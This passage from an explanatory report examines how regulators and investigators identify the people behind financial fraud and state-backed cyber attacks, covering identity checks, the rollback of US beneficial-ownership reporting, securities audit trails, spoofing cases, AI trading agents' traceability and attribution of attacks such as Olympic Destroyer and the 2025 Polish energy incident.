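The third route is to pass the check with a forged identity. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media paid a site called OnlyFake $15 for a computer-generated picture of a British passport and used it to pass the identity check at OKX, a large cryptocurrency exchange. That November FinCEN warned banks that criminals were using generative AI to alter or invent identity documents and photographs, often combining them with stolen personal details. One warning sign it listed was a customer using a webcam plug-in during a live video check, since a plug-in can replace the camera's picture with a synthetic face. Some AI companies check their own customers with the same document-and-selfie method, so their checks have the same weaknesses.

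North Korea has used stolen identities on a large scale. Its government sends programmers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, to take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and send their pay home. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. According to the Justice Department, the workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get jobs at 309 American companies, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million.

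The employers posted work laptops to Chapman's house, thinking their new employees lived there. Agents later seized more than 90 laptops from the house. The workers logged in to the laptops from overseas, so each connection seemed to come from Arizona. When an employer checked a new hire's name, birth date and social security number, the details matched because they belonged to a real American who knew nothing about the job.

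Hiring checks aren't KYC in the legal sense, but they rely on the same evidence. Some of the wages went into Chapman's own bank accounts, which were in her true name. The customer checks on those accounts worked as intended and helped prosecutors send her to prison, but they did not identify the men doing the work. When the principal is well organised, KYC probably tends to identify only the helper who needed a real bank account.

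In a related case announced in June 2025, the Justice Department alleged that helpers in the United States had also set up several shell companies, with websites and bank accounts, to make the overseas workers look like employees of American firms.

### The American register

A government register of owners could help banks and police check what customers tell them. The United States built one and is now dismantling most of it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from January 2024 about 32 million companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The definition used both tests, covering anyone with substantial control or 25% of the ownership. The register was meant for investigators and for banks that had the customer's consent, and it was closed to the public.

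In March 2025, after a run of lawsuits, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners. It made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz) puts the number of companies still covered at about 20,000, or 0.06% of the 32 million originally covered. All of them are foreign companies registered to do business in America, and they do not have to report owners who are "US persons", broadly American citizens and residents.

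FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already filed. It plans to do this in one pass through the database, identifying the records by details such as an American passport or driving licence. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) puts the number of reports American companies filed before the exemption at about 15 million.

The U.S. Treasury's first argument, made by Secretary Scott Bessent in the department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), is that the requirement burdens millions of law-abiding owners and that removing it does not compromise national security. The legal argument, which Leddy takes from the rule's preamble in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, is that Congress told Treasury to weigh useful information against the burden on honest businesses and let it exempt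 whole classes of company. FinCEN cites privacy and the risk of a breach as reasons to delete the data. If the government no longer needs the data, it has little reason to keep millions of people's personal details in one place where a hacker could find them.

The critics dispute the premise that the information is of little use. The Act allows an exemption only where reports from a class of companies would not serve the public interest and "would not be highly useful" to investigators (quoted in Federal Register, 2025). The head of the National District Attorneys Association, in the FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections*, says the exemption has "significantly hindered" prosecutors in separating bad actors from legitimate businesses. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, is more measured. Its *Corporate Transparency* (2026)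 notes that most states collect the names of directors or managers, who may not be the owners. It recommends that Treasury find ways to fill the gap, but Treasury disagreed.

On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. It was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun deleting reports, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Deletion is the more worrying part of the policy. A court or a later Congress can restore the reporting duty, but replacing 15 million reports would mean asking every company to file again, and some will have closed.

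FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country's rating on company ownership from non-compliant to largely compliant. Pycraft reports that FATF's new evaluation of 1 December lowers it to partially compliant and rates the system's practical effectiveness on ownership "Low", as in 2016. FATF also gave the country good marks on nine of eleven outcomes and accepted that American investigators can find owners in complex cases, but it criticised them for doing so slowly, from scattered records.

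The same evaluation found that nobody checked what companies submitted to the lost register, so the manipulator could have entered his nominee's name. But that would have meant lying to the federal government, a crime that a prosecutor can prove without first proving the fraud. Now he can form a company in Delaware without reporting who owns it.

American banks must still ask corporate customers who owns them. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks have lost a source they hoped to check the answers against. Bisanz and colleagues add that the law requires FinCEN to revise the banks' rule to fit the narrower register, so the duty to ask may also change.

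### Europe and Britain

The EU had gone furthest in opening ownership data to the public. From 2018 its law required each member state to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that requirement down in cases from Luxembourg. One claimant, who owned a property company, argued that publishing his details exposed his family to kidnapping and blackmail. The court held that opening the data to everyone interfered too much with private life. Authorities and banks kept their access, and the court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in access too. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days.

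A 2024 directive turns the court's compromise into law. It gives people with a legitimate interest a right of access to the registers and requires those who run them to check the entries. Before the ruling, someone whose system an unknown agent had just attacked could have looked up a suspicious company's declared owner in a few minutes, but now he may have to show a legitimate interest first.

From July 2027 a single EU regulation will also replace most national versions of the KYC rules. It sets the threshold at "25% or more" and lets the European Commission lower it for riskier kinds of company, generally to 15% or less. The man with 13.3% of Cedar would fall below a 15% threshold too. But control through a chain of companies is a separate ground for naming someone, so his majorities at Alder and Birch would count. The regulation also obliges nominees to disclose whom they act for, though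 a nominee paid to keep quiet may not comply.

Britain left the EU before the ruling and has kept its register free and open to everyone. The register's weakness was that people could appear on it under made-up names such as "Mr XXXXXX". Since 18 November 2025 new company directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the British registry, either with a photo document and a face scan or through a regulated agent such as an accountant. Existing directors had a year to do the same, and the people whom companies list as their owners must also prove their identity.

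That should remove the invented names and make it riskier to register a company in a stranger's name. It will do less about the director in the manipulation example, who would pass because he is a real person with a valid passport.

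## Audit trails in securities markets

A broker's file on a customer helps investigators only once they know which broker to ask and about which account. In securities markets, they can learn this from an audit trail, a time-stamped record that lets them reconstruct a sequence of acts and tie it to accounts. The main American one is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for shares and stock options on every US exchange.

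### One order, step by step

Suppose Cedar Ltd, the invented company with a hidden 13.3% owner, has an account at an American broker. Its trading program places an order to buy 500 shares at $12.40, raises the price by a cent, and cancels the order two seconds later.

| Step | What goes into the trail |
| --- | --- |
| The program decides to buy | Nothing |
| The broker receives the order | Time, share, price, quantity and a code for Cedar's account |
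| The broker sends it to an exchange | Time, destination and an order number |
| The exchange receives it | Time, sending broker and the exchange's own order number |
| The program raises the price | Time and new terms |
| The program cancels | Time and quantity cancelled |

If someone had sold to Cedar in those two seconds, the trail would also contain the trade and the order on the other side.

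The broker and the exchange give the same order different numbers, so the database has to link their reports. In what the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) calls a "daisy chain", each report shares an order number with the one before it, and the database gives the whole chain a single number. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade. Regulators get the raw data a day later, and the corrected and linked version six days after the trade. They can therefore use the trail to reconstruct what happened last week, but not to stop anything while it is happening.

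The data are fairly clean. The CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) gives brokers' error rates for March 2026 as 0.46% of records for shares and 0.14% for options. A bigger gap arises when a broker merges several customers' orders into one larger order before sending it out. The SEC has excused some firms until January 2028 from linking the merged order to the originals, because their internal systems aren't directly connected. An investigator who traces such an order back from the exchange may therefore have to ask the broker which customers placed the original orders.

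### Why the SEC wanted one database

During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares was at one point down almost 1,000 points on the day, about 9%, and most of the fall reversed within half an hour. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) took almost five months to publish a full account.

Incomplete records were part of the difficulty. For decades the SEC had sent brokers questionnaires known as "blue sheets", after the colour of the paper, which it made electronic in the late 1980s. Blue sheets identify the customer but cover only completed trades, so someone who places large orders and cancels them barely appears in them. Settlements with the SEC had also required two audit trails of orders, begun in 1996 and 2000, but each covered only part of the market. The SEC describes combining such sources as slow and prone to error.

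The SEC proposed a single audit trail 20 days after the 2010 crash and adopted it as Rule 613 in July 2012. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC Takes Action to Curb Skyrocketing Costs of Consolidated Audit Trail* treats the crash as the reason for the rule. The exchanges did not declare the system complete until July 2024, and it still left out futures, the CFTC-regulated market where the crash began.

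### Codes in place of names

The original plan was to store customers' names and social security numbers in the database. After years of objections about privacy, the SEC replaced them with codes. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued in January, describes how an individual gets one:

1. The broker's software converts the customer's social security number into a different value and sends only that value.
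2. A separate part of the system converts this value again, into a CAT Customer ID. The broker never learns it.
3. The database attaches the ID to the customer's orders, through the account codes each broker reports.

Two brokers that start from the same social security number get the same customer ID. Without knowing who the person is, a regulator can therefore see that one person was buying through one broker and selling through another. This is the trail's main advance over earlier systems. In the example of the manipulated share, the ID would expose a man who held both accounts in his own name, but like the LEI, it would not connect two companies with the same secret owner.

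To get a customer's name, the regulator looks up which account codes belong to the customer ID, works out which brokers reported them, and asks those brokers who the customer is. Until recently, the database held some names. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most Americans, and the January 2026 order extended the exemption to everyone, including foreigners, companies and people authorised to trade on someone else's account. The order also required the exchanges to have the stored details deleted.

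The SEC reasons that a regulator can still find an investor's name "relatively efficiently" through the broker, while a database of every investor in America would attract hackers. The security concern is hard to dispute. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports an inspector general's inquiry into leaked case files at the SEC itself. The efficiency claim is weaker, at least for now, because the blue-sheet system does not use the audit trail's account codes and regulators have to make the requests by hand. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, was still considering how to build a replacement in the spring of 2026.

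The problem is worst for foreign customers, who may show one broker a passport and another a national identity card. The system can then produce two IDs for the same person, which the SEC acknowledges may hide the full extent of that person's trading. With names also removed, a regulator is less likely to notice that both IDs belong to the same customer.

### Cost, lawsuits and exemptions

In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run and to take in 58 billion records a day. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) of 27 March, which made further cuts, gives the number of events in 2024 as 154 trillion. Over 252 trading days that is

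154,000 billion ÷ 252 ≈ 611 billion a day,

more than ten times the forecast. (Sherwood News, in an article on the trail's completion, has a lower figure, above 400 billion.) Cloud computing cost $135 million that year, or about 88 cents per million events, which is cheap for what it is. The trouble is the number of events, most of which have nothing to do with misconduct. Software that constantly revises its quotes produces a great many of them, and trading agents would presumably add more.

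The trail's cost led to a dispute over who should pay. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the funding scheme on 25 July 2025 but left the trail itself in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the trail's fee for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that too. SIFMA's *ASA and Citadel Securities v. SEC* (2026) shows that by May the dispute included whether exchanges could collect the fees before the court ruled.

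The SEC has been cutting the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail, which has a 2026 budget of about $156 million. Part of the saving comes from keeping less data. The exchanges may now delete data older than three years, whereas an exemption of September 2025 had set the limit at five. In complicated cases, losing the older data may end up costing more than storing it would have.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed scrapping Rule 613 and running the Consolidated Audit Trail itself. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that Congress would pay for the trail and that the plan would save more than $100 million a year. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same data. The proposal is open for public comment until 25 January 2027, so the trail still operates under the existing arrangement.

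### The European design

Under the EU's 2018 "No LEI, no trade" rules, an investment firm must report each completed trade by the end of the next working day, in 65 fields. The report identifies a client who is a person by name, birth date and national identity number. Two more fields identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out, using an employee's identity number or a code for the algorithm.

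| | US trail | EU rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled orders | In the central database | In each exchange's own records, which regulators can request |
| Customer | A code | A name or an LEI |
| Decision-maker in the firm | No identifying code for an algorithm | A code for the employee or algorithm |

A European regulator can sort a bank's trades by algorithm and find that one program was responsible for all the unusual ones, which the American database does not allow. An American regulator can follow a cancelled order across all the country's exchanges without asking each one for its files. The American design is therefore better for catching manipulation through fake orders but worse for finding out who or what decided on a trade.

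The algorithm fields cover only decisions made inside the reporting firm. If Cedar's own program decides to buy and Cedar's broker only executes the trade, the broker reports Cedar as the client and leaves the investment-decision field empty. Only a client that is a regulated investment firm would have to identify its algorithm. Each field also has room for only one decision-maker, so when several people or programs contribute to executing a trade, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it has set in advance.

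Investigators also need accurate clocks to tell which of two events came first. The EU allows high-frequency traders' clocks to differ from official time by up to 100 microseconds (a tenth of a millisecond), and those of most other electronic trading systems by up to one millisecond. The SEC's November proposal would allow up to 50 milliseconds for most business clocks and one second for those used only for manual orders, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). If one broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, two events almost 100 milliseconds apart can appear in the wrong order. A fast program can place and cancel many orders in that time. Such errors matter most when two accounts at different brokers seem to be working together and an investigator needs to know which acted first.

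### Marking the order itself

Since March 2023, Hong Kong has required brokers to give every client a number, send the client's name and identity-document details to a central database, and put the number on each order. The regulator can then look up the client's name without contacting the broker, which avoids delay and the risk of a tip-off to the client. The American trail could once do something similar but no longer can. Clients who refuse consent to the use of their data can only sell what they already hold. The system is weaker when the client is an overseas broker not regulated in Hong Kong, because the number then identifies the broker but not the broker's customers.

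In February 2025, India's securities regulator issued rules for private investors who trade by software, and phased them in over the following year. Orders from such software carry an identifier from the exchange. An investor whose program sends more than ten orders a second must register it, while slower programs share a generic tag. The software must also connect from a fixed internet address that the broker has approved in advance, using a key specific to the client. A regulator can therefore tell which orders came from software and find every order sent by a registered program. If hundreds of customers buy the same program from one seller and it misfires, the common tag links their orders, which in the American audit trail would look like the same mistake made by hundreds of unconnected people.

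The rules also separate programs whose logic the user can see and reproduce from those whose logic is hidden. Anyone selling the hidden kind must register as a research analyst and keep a report on each program. A change in a program's logic requires a fresh registration.

Under Chinese rules in force since October 2024, anyone who trades by program must first report the account, the size and source of the money, the type of strategy, the maximum order rate and the software used. Heavier duties apply to an account that reaches 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day. Investors in mainland China also trade through accounts registered centrally in their own names, so the regulator can usually identify the investor behind an order. It can also use the filing to check whether an account trades as its owner said it would, which isn't possible with the data in the American audit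 trail.

All of this depends on the filing being true. A government that can see everyone's trades by name can also use that information for other purposes. Critics of the American trail raised the same fear, although that system is much milder. Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

### Navinder Sarao and the missing five years

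The best-known spoofing case shows that identifying the trader may be the easy part of an investigation. *Spoofing* means placing orders one intends to cancel, to make others think there is more buying or selling than there is. Navinder Sarao spoofed S&P 500 futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London.

Sarao had a commercial trading program modified to place several large sell orders a few price steps above the market and move them whenever the market moved, to keep them from being filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, and Sarao profited from the movement. On the day of the Flash Crash, he ran the program for more than two hours. US authorities valued the orders at $170 million to $200 million, at times more than a fifth of all the sell orders visible in that market, and counted over 19,000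 changes to them. He switched the program off minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

Police arrested Navinder Sarao on 21 April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash. The CME had known who he was all along. Its rules required an operator's identifier on each order, and it had been questioning him about his orders before the crash. According to the criminal complaint, he told his broker in May 2010 that he had called the exchange and told it to "kiss my ass".

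The delay came from a focus on completed trades. The official account of September 2010 concentrated on a mutual-fund company's completed sale of 75,000 futures contracts. Sarao's program was designed not to trade, so a search through completed transactions would largely miss it. Attention turned to the cancelled orders only after a private trader noticed the pattern while replaying the day's orders and reported it to the CFTC around 2012.

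Prosecutors then had to show that he had meant to cancel his orders. Honest traders also cancel orders often, and order data don't record intent. His emails to programmers about the features he wanted were much better evidence, but getting them took time and help from British authorities. Congress didn't outlaw spoofing by name until July 2010, two months after the crash, and the ban took effect a year later. Prosecutors therefore relied on fraud and manipulation charges for the day of the crash and brought the spoofing charge for later trading.

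Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year's home confinement. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

The Consolidated Audit Trail would not have caught Sarao, because it doesn't cover futures. If someone did the same thing with shares today, the trail would contain every cancelled order, which is a large improvement. But the new three-year limit would let the exchanges delete the data almost two years before an arrest as late as Sarao's. Brokers must keep some of their own records for six years, but an investigator would have to collect and join them by hand, as investigators did before 2012.

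### Avalon's traders and Lek's account

In the second case, the name on the account was correct, but regulators could learn very little from it. Avalon FA, a trading firm in Kyiv, was a customer of Lek Securities, a New York broker. Avalon let day traders, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, trade American shares through sub-accounts of its own account at Lek. Lek treated Avalon as the only customer and the traders as Avalon's concern.

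Some of the traders used *layering*, a form of spoofing with orders at several prices. A trader who wanted to buy cheaply would place a batch of sell orders to push the price down, buy with a small order on the other side, then cancel the batch and do the reverse to sell. Others bought or sold shares to move the price of options they held. The SEC sued in March 2017 and put the profits at more than $28 million over nearly six years.

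Sergey Pustelnik, the broker at Lek responsible for Avalon's account, should have been watching its trading, but he secretly helped run Avalon with its official owner, Nathan Fayyer. Exchanges and regulators had questioned Lek about the trading as early as 2012. Lek introduced a control against layering, then loosened it after Avalon complained. In November 2019 a jury found Avalon, Fayyer and Pustelnik liable. Lek and its chief executive, Samuel Lek, had settled shortly before the trial, and FINRA and several exchanges later barred him from the industry.

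The SEC won without identifying each trader. It could sue the firm that gave them access and the men who ran it, and it could sue the broker under a rule made for that purpose.

That rule, the *market access rule* or Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's own identifier. The rule requires the broker to check every order before it reaches the exchange and to block any that exceed a customer's credit limit, look like mistakes or would break rules that apply before a trade. The broker must also limit access to people and accounts it has approved and run the controls itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

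A broker can therefore be held responsible for a customer's orders even if nobody finds out who or what produced them. The first case under the rule, in 2013, involved no disguise. Knight Capital, a large trading firm, had put new software on seven of its eight servers and left old code running on the eighth. In 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, the firm made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million. No employee had intended the trades, but Knight paid a $12 million penalty for failing to keep adequate controls.

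This is a promising model for AI agents because it doesn't require understanding the software or proving anyone's intent. Its weakness is that it relies on a business to police customers who pay it commissions, which is why Avalon was able to keep trading for years.

### What the trail would show about an agent

If Cedar replaced its old trading program with an AI agent, nothing in the American audit trail would change. The account code and customer ID would also be the same if Cedar's managing director, or a thief with its access key, sent the orders. A regulator who wants to know who or what sent them has to ask Cedar, and the answer is only as reliable as Cedar's own records.

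Records of what agents did may be poor. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an example from outside securities markets, in which agents carried out customer checks for a consumer-credit product. The institution's access system was designed for human employees with defined jobs. The agents ran under general-purpose service accounts with far more permissions than any one task needed, and auditors found permissions that no job justified. The team had logs of the agents' actions but could not match them to the corresponding decisions. When one agent delegated part of a decision to another, it was unclear from the records which agent had made it.

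Their remedy was to tie the evidence to a case number and to treat the messages between agents, rather than the calls to the AI model, as the main record. This was one deployment, described by the people who built it, and it did no trading. But a trading firm that runs a dozen agents under one key would have the same problem, and in the EU it would still have to enter one decision-maker in each field. American bank regulators have so far given little help. Guda and colleagues note that the regulators' revised guidance on managing model risk, issued in April 2026, excludes AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving".

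Tagging an agent as an algorithm is difficult because the agent may change often. The EU requires a separate code for each set of program code or trading strategy, which makes sense for a program that its developers revise every few months. But an agent might review its results each evening and rewrite its strategy. Read literally, the European rule would then require a new code each time, and India's would require a new registration for a seller's hidden-logic program. After 250 trading days, the firm could have 250 codes for what it regards as one agent. If the firm keeps the old code, a regulator who groups trades by that code may be comparing strategies with nothing in common. The agent can also change without any action by the firm, when the company hosting its underlying model replaces that model with a newer version.

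In that situation, the tag still groups one agent's orders and identifies the people who can switch the agent off, but it can't also describe how the agent trades. A sensible arrangement would probably keep the tag fixed while the agent works for the same principal, and require the firm to save a dated copy of the instructions, code and model version behind each change. The regulator could then ask what was running at 10:15 on a given morning. European rules are a step in this direction because they require a firm to test an algorithm, and a designated person to approve it, before any substantial update, though somebody would have to decide which of an agent's nightly revisions count as substantial.

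Tags also depend on orders arriving through a channel meant for software. An agent that opens the broker's ordinary website and clicks "buy", as a person would, sends an order that looks manual and carries no algorithm tag. An operator could also stay under India's threshold by splitting orders across accounts. Fifty accounts, each sending nine orders a second, could together send 450 a second without anyone registering a program. The operator would need fifty customers willing to lend or rent out their names, but judging from the customer checks, such people do not seem hard to find.

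## Attributing deniable attacks

Audit trails catch people who have to go through a regulated business to get what they want. Someone who wants to stop a power station doesn't need to go through one, and a government that sends him will usually try to hide its role. A *gray-zone attack* is a hostile act by or for a state, kept below open war and arranged so that the state can deny it. Examples include wiping a power company's computers, burning down a warehouse and cutting a seabed cable. The EU calls a campaign of such acts "hybrid", as in *Hybrid threats / Russia*, a statement by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, about Russia and its military intelligence agency, the GRU.

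Investigators of these attacks often have no register or customer file to consult, so they depend on attribution.

### Machine, operator, state

Attribution can stop at any of three levels. The lowest is the machine or tool, such as the server that sent the commands or the ship that dragged its anchor. Above it is the operator, meaning the people who used the machine. At the top is the state that ordered or paid for the act. (Whether the law then holds the state responsible depends on separate tests of control.)

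Correctly identifying the machine used in an attack can mislead investigators about who controlled it. When attackers broke into a Polish energy company in December 2025, they tried to route their traffic through a server used by a programming school for children in Vladivostok. The server points to Russia, but ESET, a Slovak security company, thinks the attackers had probably hacked the school too.

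Attribution at the operator level often yields an invented name. Security companies group intrusions that share tools, servers and habits, and each company labels the clusters itself. The cluster that Cisco calls Static Tundra is Berserk Bear to CrowdStrike, Ghost Blizzard to Microsoft and Dragonfly to Symantec. Such a label refers to whoever carried out the grouped intrusions, and identifying the actual office behind it takes further evidence.

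### How analysts reach a judgement

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a matter of degree and involves more than technical evidence. It divides the work into a technical layer (how the intruder got in), an operational layer (what kind of attack and attacker were involved) and a strategic layer (who was responsible and why). Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic one, because logs and code can show how someone broke in but rarely show why. An investigation doesn't always start at the technical layer, since a tip from a spy may come before any alarm on the network.

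Intruders reuse addresses, servers and code to save effort, and these technical traces let analysts link one attack to another. For example, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared some complex modules that were not widely available.

Attackers' habits can also help identify them. A 2014 American indictment of five Chinese military officers described control servers that went inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan concede that working hours and traces of language in the code are easy to fake, but investigators use both to support what they already suspect.

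The choice of target narrows the list of suspects. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, while one piece of malware searched its victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests a government. The preparation an attack requires can narrow the list further. Whoever built Stuxnet needed a copy of Iran's centrifuges to test it on, and few governments could have managed that.

Payments can be traced because attackers often rent their servers, and hosting companies keep registration and billing records. In their 2018 indictment over the hacking of the Democratic Party, American prosecutors described one pool of bitcoin used to pay for servers and web domains in different parts of the operation.

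Much of the best published evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. A researcher at CrowdStrike used domain registration records to link an intruder's nickname, "cpyy", to a man called Chen Ping. He then found Chen's online photo album, with a folder named "office". He used military hats and buildings in the pictures to locate the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army signals unit.

Governments can also draw on secret intelligence. In the Moonlight Maze case, a series of break-ins to American defence and research networks in the late 1990s, military investigators combined the FBI's forensic data with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead photographs to see whether particular buildings had acquired new communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan use the case to explain why states with strong intelligence agencies attribute attacks better than even very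 capable companies. But in 2014 companies published the most detailed reports, because governments were protecting their sources. Outsiders therefore often have to choose between a company's evidence, which they can check, and a government's conclusion, which may rest on better evidence they will never see.

Analysts combine all this by testing competing hypotheses against the evidence, and sometimes a second team tries to refute the first team's answer. The danger is that analysts find the culprit they expected. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to a few Saudi Shia activists and then assume, without much evidence, that Iran ordered it.

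### What "medium confidence" means

Published attributions usually come with a grade, such as "medium confidence". In American intelligence standards, confidence describes how good the evidence behind an estimate is, not how probable the estimate is. For example, a person who has tested a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. The standards have separate terms for probability, such as "likely" for a chance of 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%.

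Security companies use the same words more loosely and seldom attach numbers. A reader can take "medium confidence" to mean that the company thinks its answer is right but sees a realistic way it could be wrong. When the company gives its reasons for and against its answer, they are more useful than the confidence level.

### What a familiar tool proves

Suppose investigators find a *wiper*, a program that destroys data, on a power company's computers, and recognise it as one that group A has used before. Before the find, they had put the chance that A was responsible at 20%, based on the target and the timing. From past cases, they estimate that A uses this wiper in 60% of its attacks and that all other groups use it in 3% of theirs.

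Now picture 1,000 similar attacks. Group A carried out 200 of them and used the wiper in 120. Others carried out 800 and used the wiper in 24. The wiper appears in 144 attacks altogether, and A is behind 120 of them:

120 ÷ 144 = 83%

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds. The odds before the discovery were 1 to 4. The wiper is 60 ÷ 3 = 20 times as common in A's attacks as in other people's, so the odds become 20 to 4, or 5 to 1.

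The result depends heavily on how often other groups use the wiper. If somebody publishes its code, other groups might use it in 30% of their attacks. If the code stays private, rivals could still recover copies from A's old victims and plant them to frame A, so the wiper might appear in 15% of other groups' attacks.

| Situation | A's attacks with the wiper | Others' attacks with the wiper | Chance that A did it |
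| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost nobody else has it | 120 | 24 | 83% |
| Rivals sometimes plant it | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| The code is public | 120 | 240 | 33% |

If A responds to the leak by using the wiper in only 30% of its own attacks, the chance that A was responsible falls to 20%, the same as before anyone found the wiper. Investigators then can't use the discovery as evidence for or against A's involvement.

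A second clue may add little if the same deception could explain both. Suppose the attack also came from a server that A has used before, which is five times as common in A's attacks as in others'. With the private wiper, the odds that A was responsible would rise from 5:1 to 25:1, or 96%. But multiplying the odds this way assumes that the clues are independent, and someone who planted A's wiper might also have broken into A's server.

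These numbers are invented, and real analysts rarely have good ones. The hardest to estimate is how often attackers plant evidence, because when the planted evidence fools analysts, they record the attack as the work of the framed group.

### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, somebody planted evidence in malware called Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics as the Games opened in PyeongChang, South Korea. Five days after the opening, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) described similarities between its code and that of various earlier malware but found no conclusive culprit. The American company suggested that the mixture might be a deliberate attempt to confuse investigators.

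Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky first thought Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, was the culprit, because the wiper's Rich header exactly matched one in Lazarus samples. A Rich header is a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools insert into a finished program to record which tools built it. Few people ever look at it, so it seemed like a fingerprint that the developers had forgotten to remove.

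*The Olympic False Flag* explains why Kaspersky's researchers changed their minds. While investigating on site in South Korea, they noticed that the apparent motive and some of the methods didn't fit Lazarus. They then checked each feature of the header by hand and found that it didn't match the code it was supposed to describe, because somebody had copied it in. The wiper also had a file-deletion routine like one of Lazarus's, but Kaspersky considered this only a weak link.

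Exposing the forgery cleared Lazarus but did not identify the forger. In March 2018 Kaspersky still called the attribution an open question. It noted that the attackers used the privacy service NordVPN and the hosting company MonoVM, both of which accept bitcoin, and that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had shown some of the same habits. This was a hint at most, because many honest customers use such services.

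The formal attribution came two years and eight months after the attack. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six Russians on 15 October 2020 over this attack and several others. ESET and others call the hackers' group Sandworm and identify it as the GRU's Unit 74455. Western governments link Sofacy to a different GRU unit, so Kaspersky had hinted at the right agency but the wrong unit. Prosecutors who indict named individuals commit themselves to proving the case in court, which shows considerable confidence. But the six were living in Russia, and none is known to have faced trial.

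### The attack on Poland's energy system

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar sites in Poland, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company, but there was no blackout.

Nobody at the smaller of the two plants, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, realised at first that there had been an attack. A steam turbine stopped at about seven in the morning while contractors were working on the site. Staff assumed that the contractors' engineers had made an error and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, knew about the other attacks that day and decided to investigate.

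CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an inquiry of more than three months, in which analysts worked backwards from the stopped turbine to a controller inside the plant. The attackers had reached the controller from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator uses to communicate with equipment at different sites. They had logged in with the factory-set password.

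Before leaving, the attackers wrecked the controller and reset the devices they had used at the wind farm. The plant's staff destroyed more logs when they restored other machines to get the turbine running. Some of the evidence survived only because one router ran an old version of its software, which kept a list of logins through a reset. The evidence established a sequence of machines but not who had been using them.

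Investigators disagreed about who was behind the wider attack. In January, ESET (2026) attributed it to Sandworm with medium confidence. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* agreed with moderate confidence, using the company's own name for the group, ELECTRUM. But on 30 January CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* linked the attackers' servers and routers to Static Tundra. American authorities had already tied that cluster to Centre 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), a rival of the GRU.

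The disagreement was partly about how much weight to give the same evidence:

| Evidence | ESET | CERT Polska |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wiper | Works much like ZOV, a wiper that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence | Some resemblance to Sandworm's wipers, but too little to attribute it |
| The script that spread it | Functions very like ZOV's script, without strong similarity in the code | Same technique as earlier Sandworm tools, no shared code |
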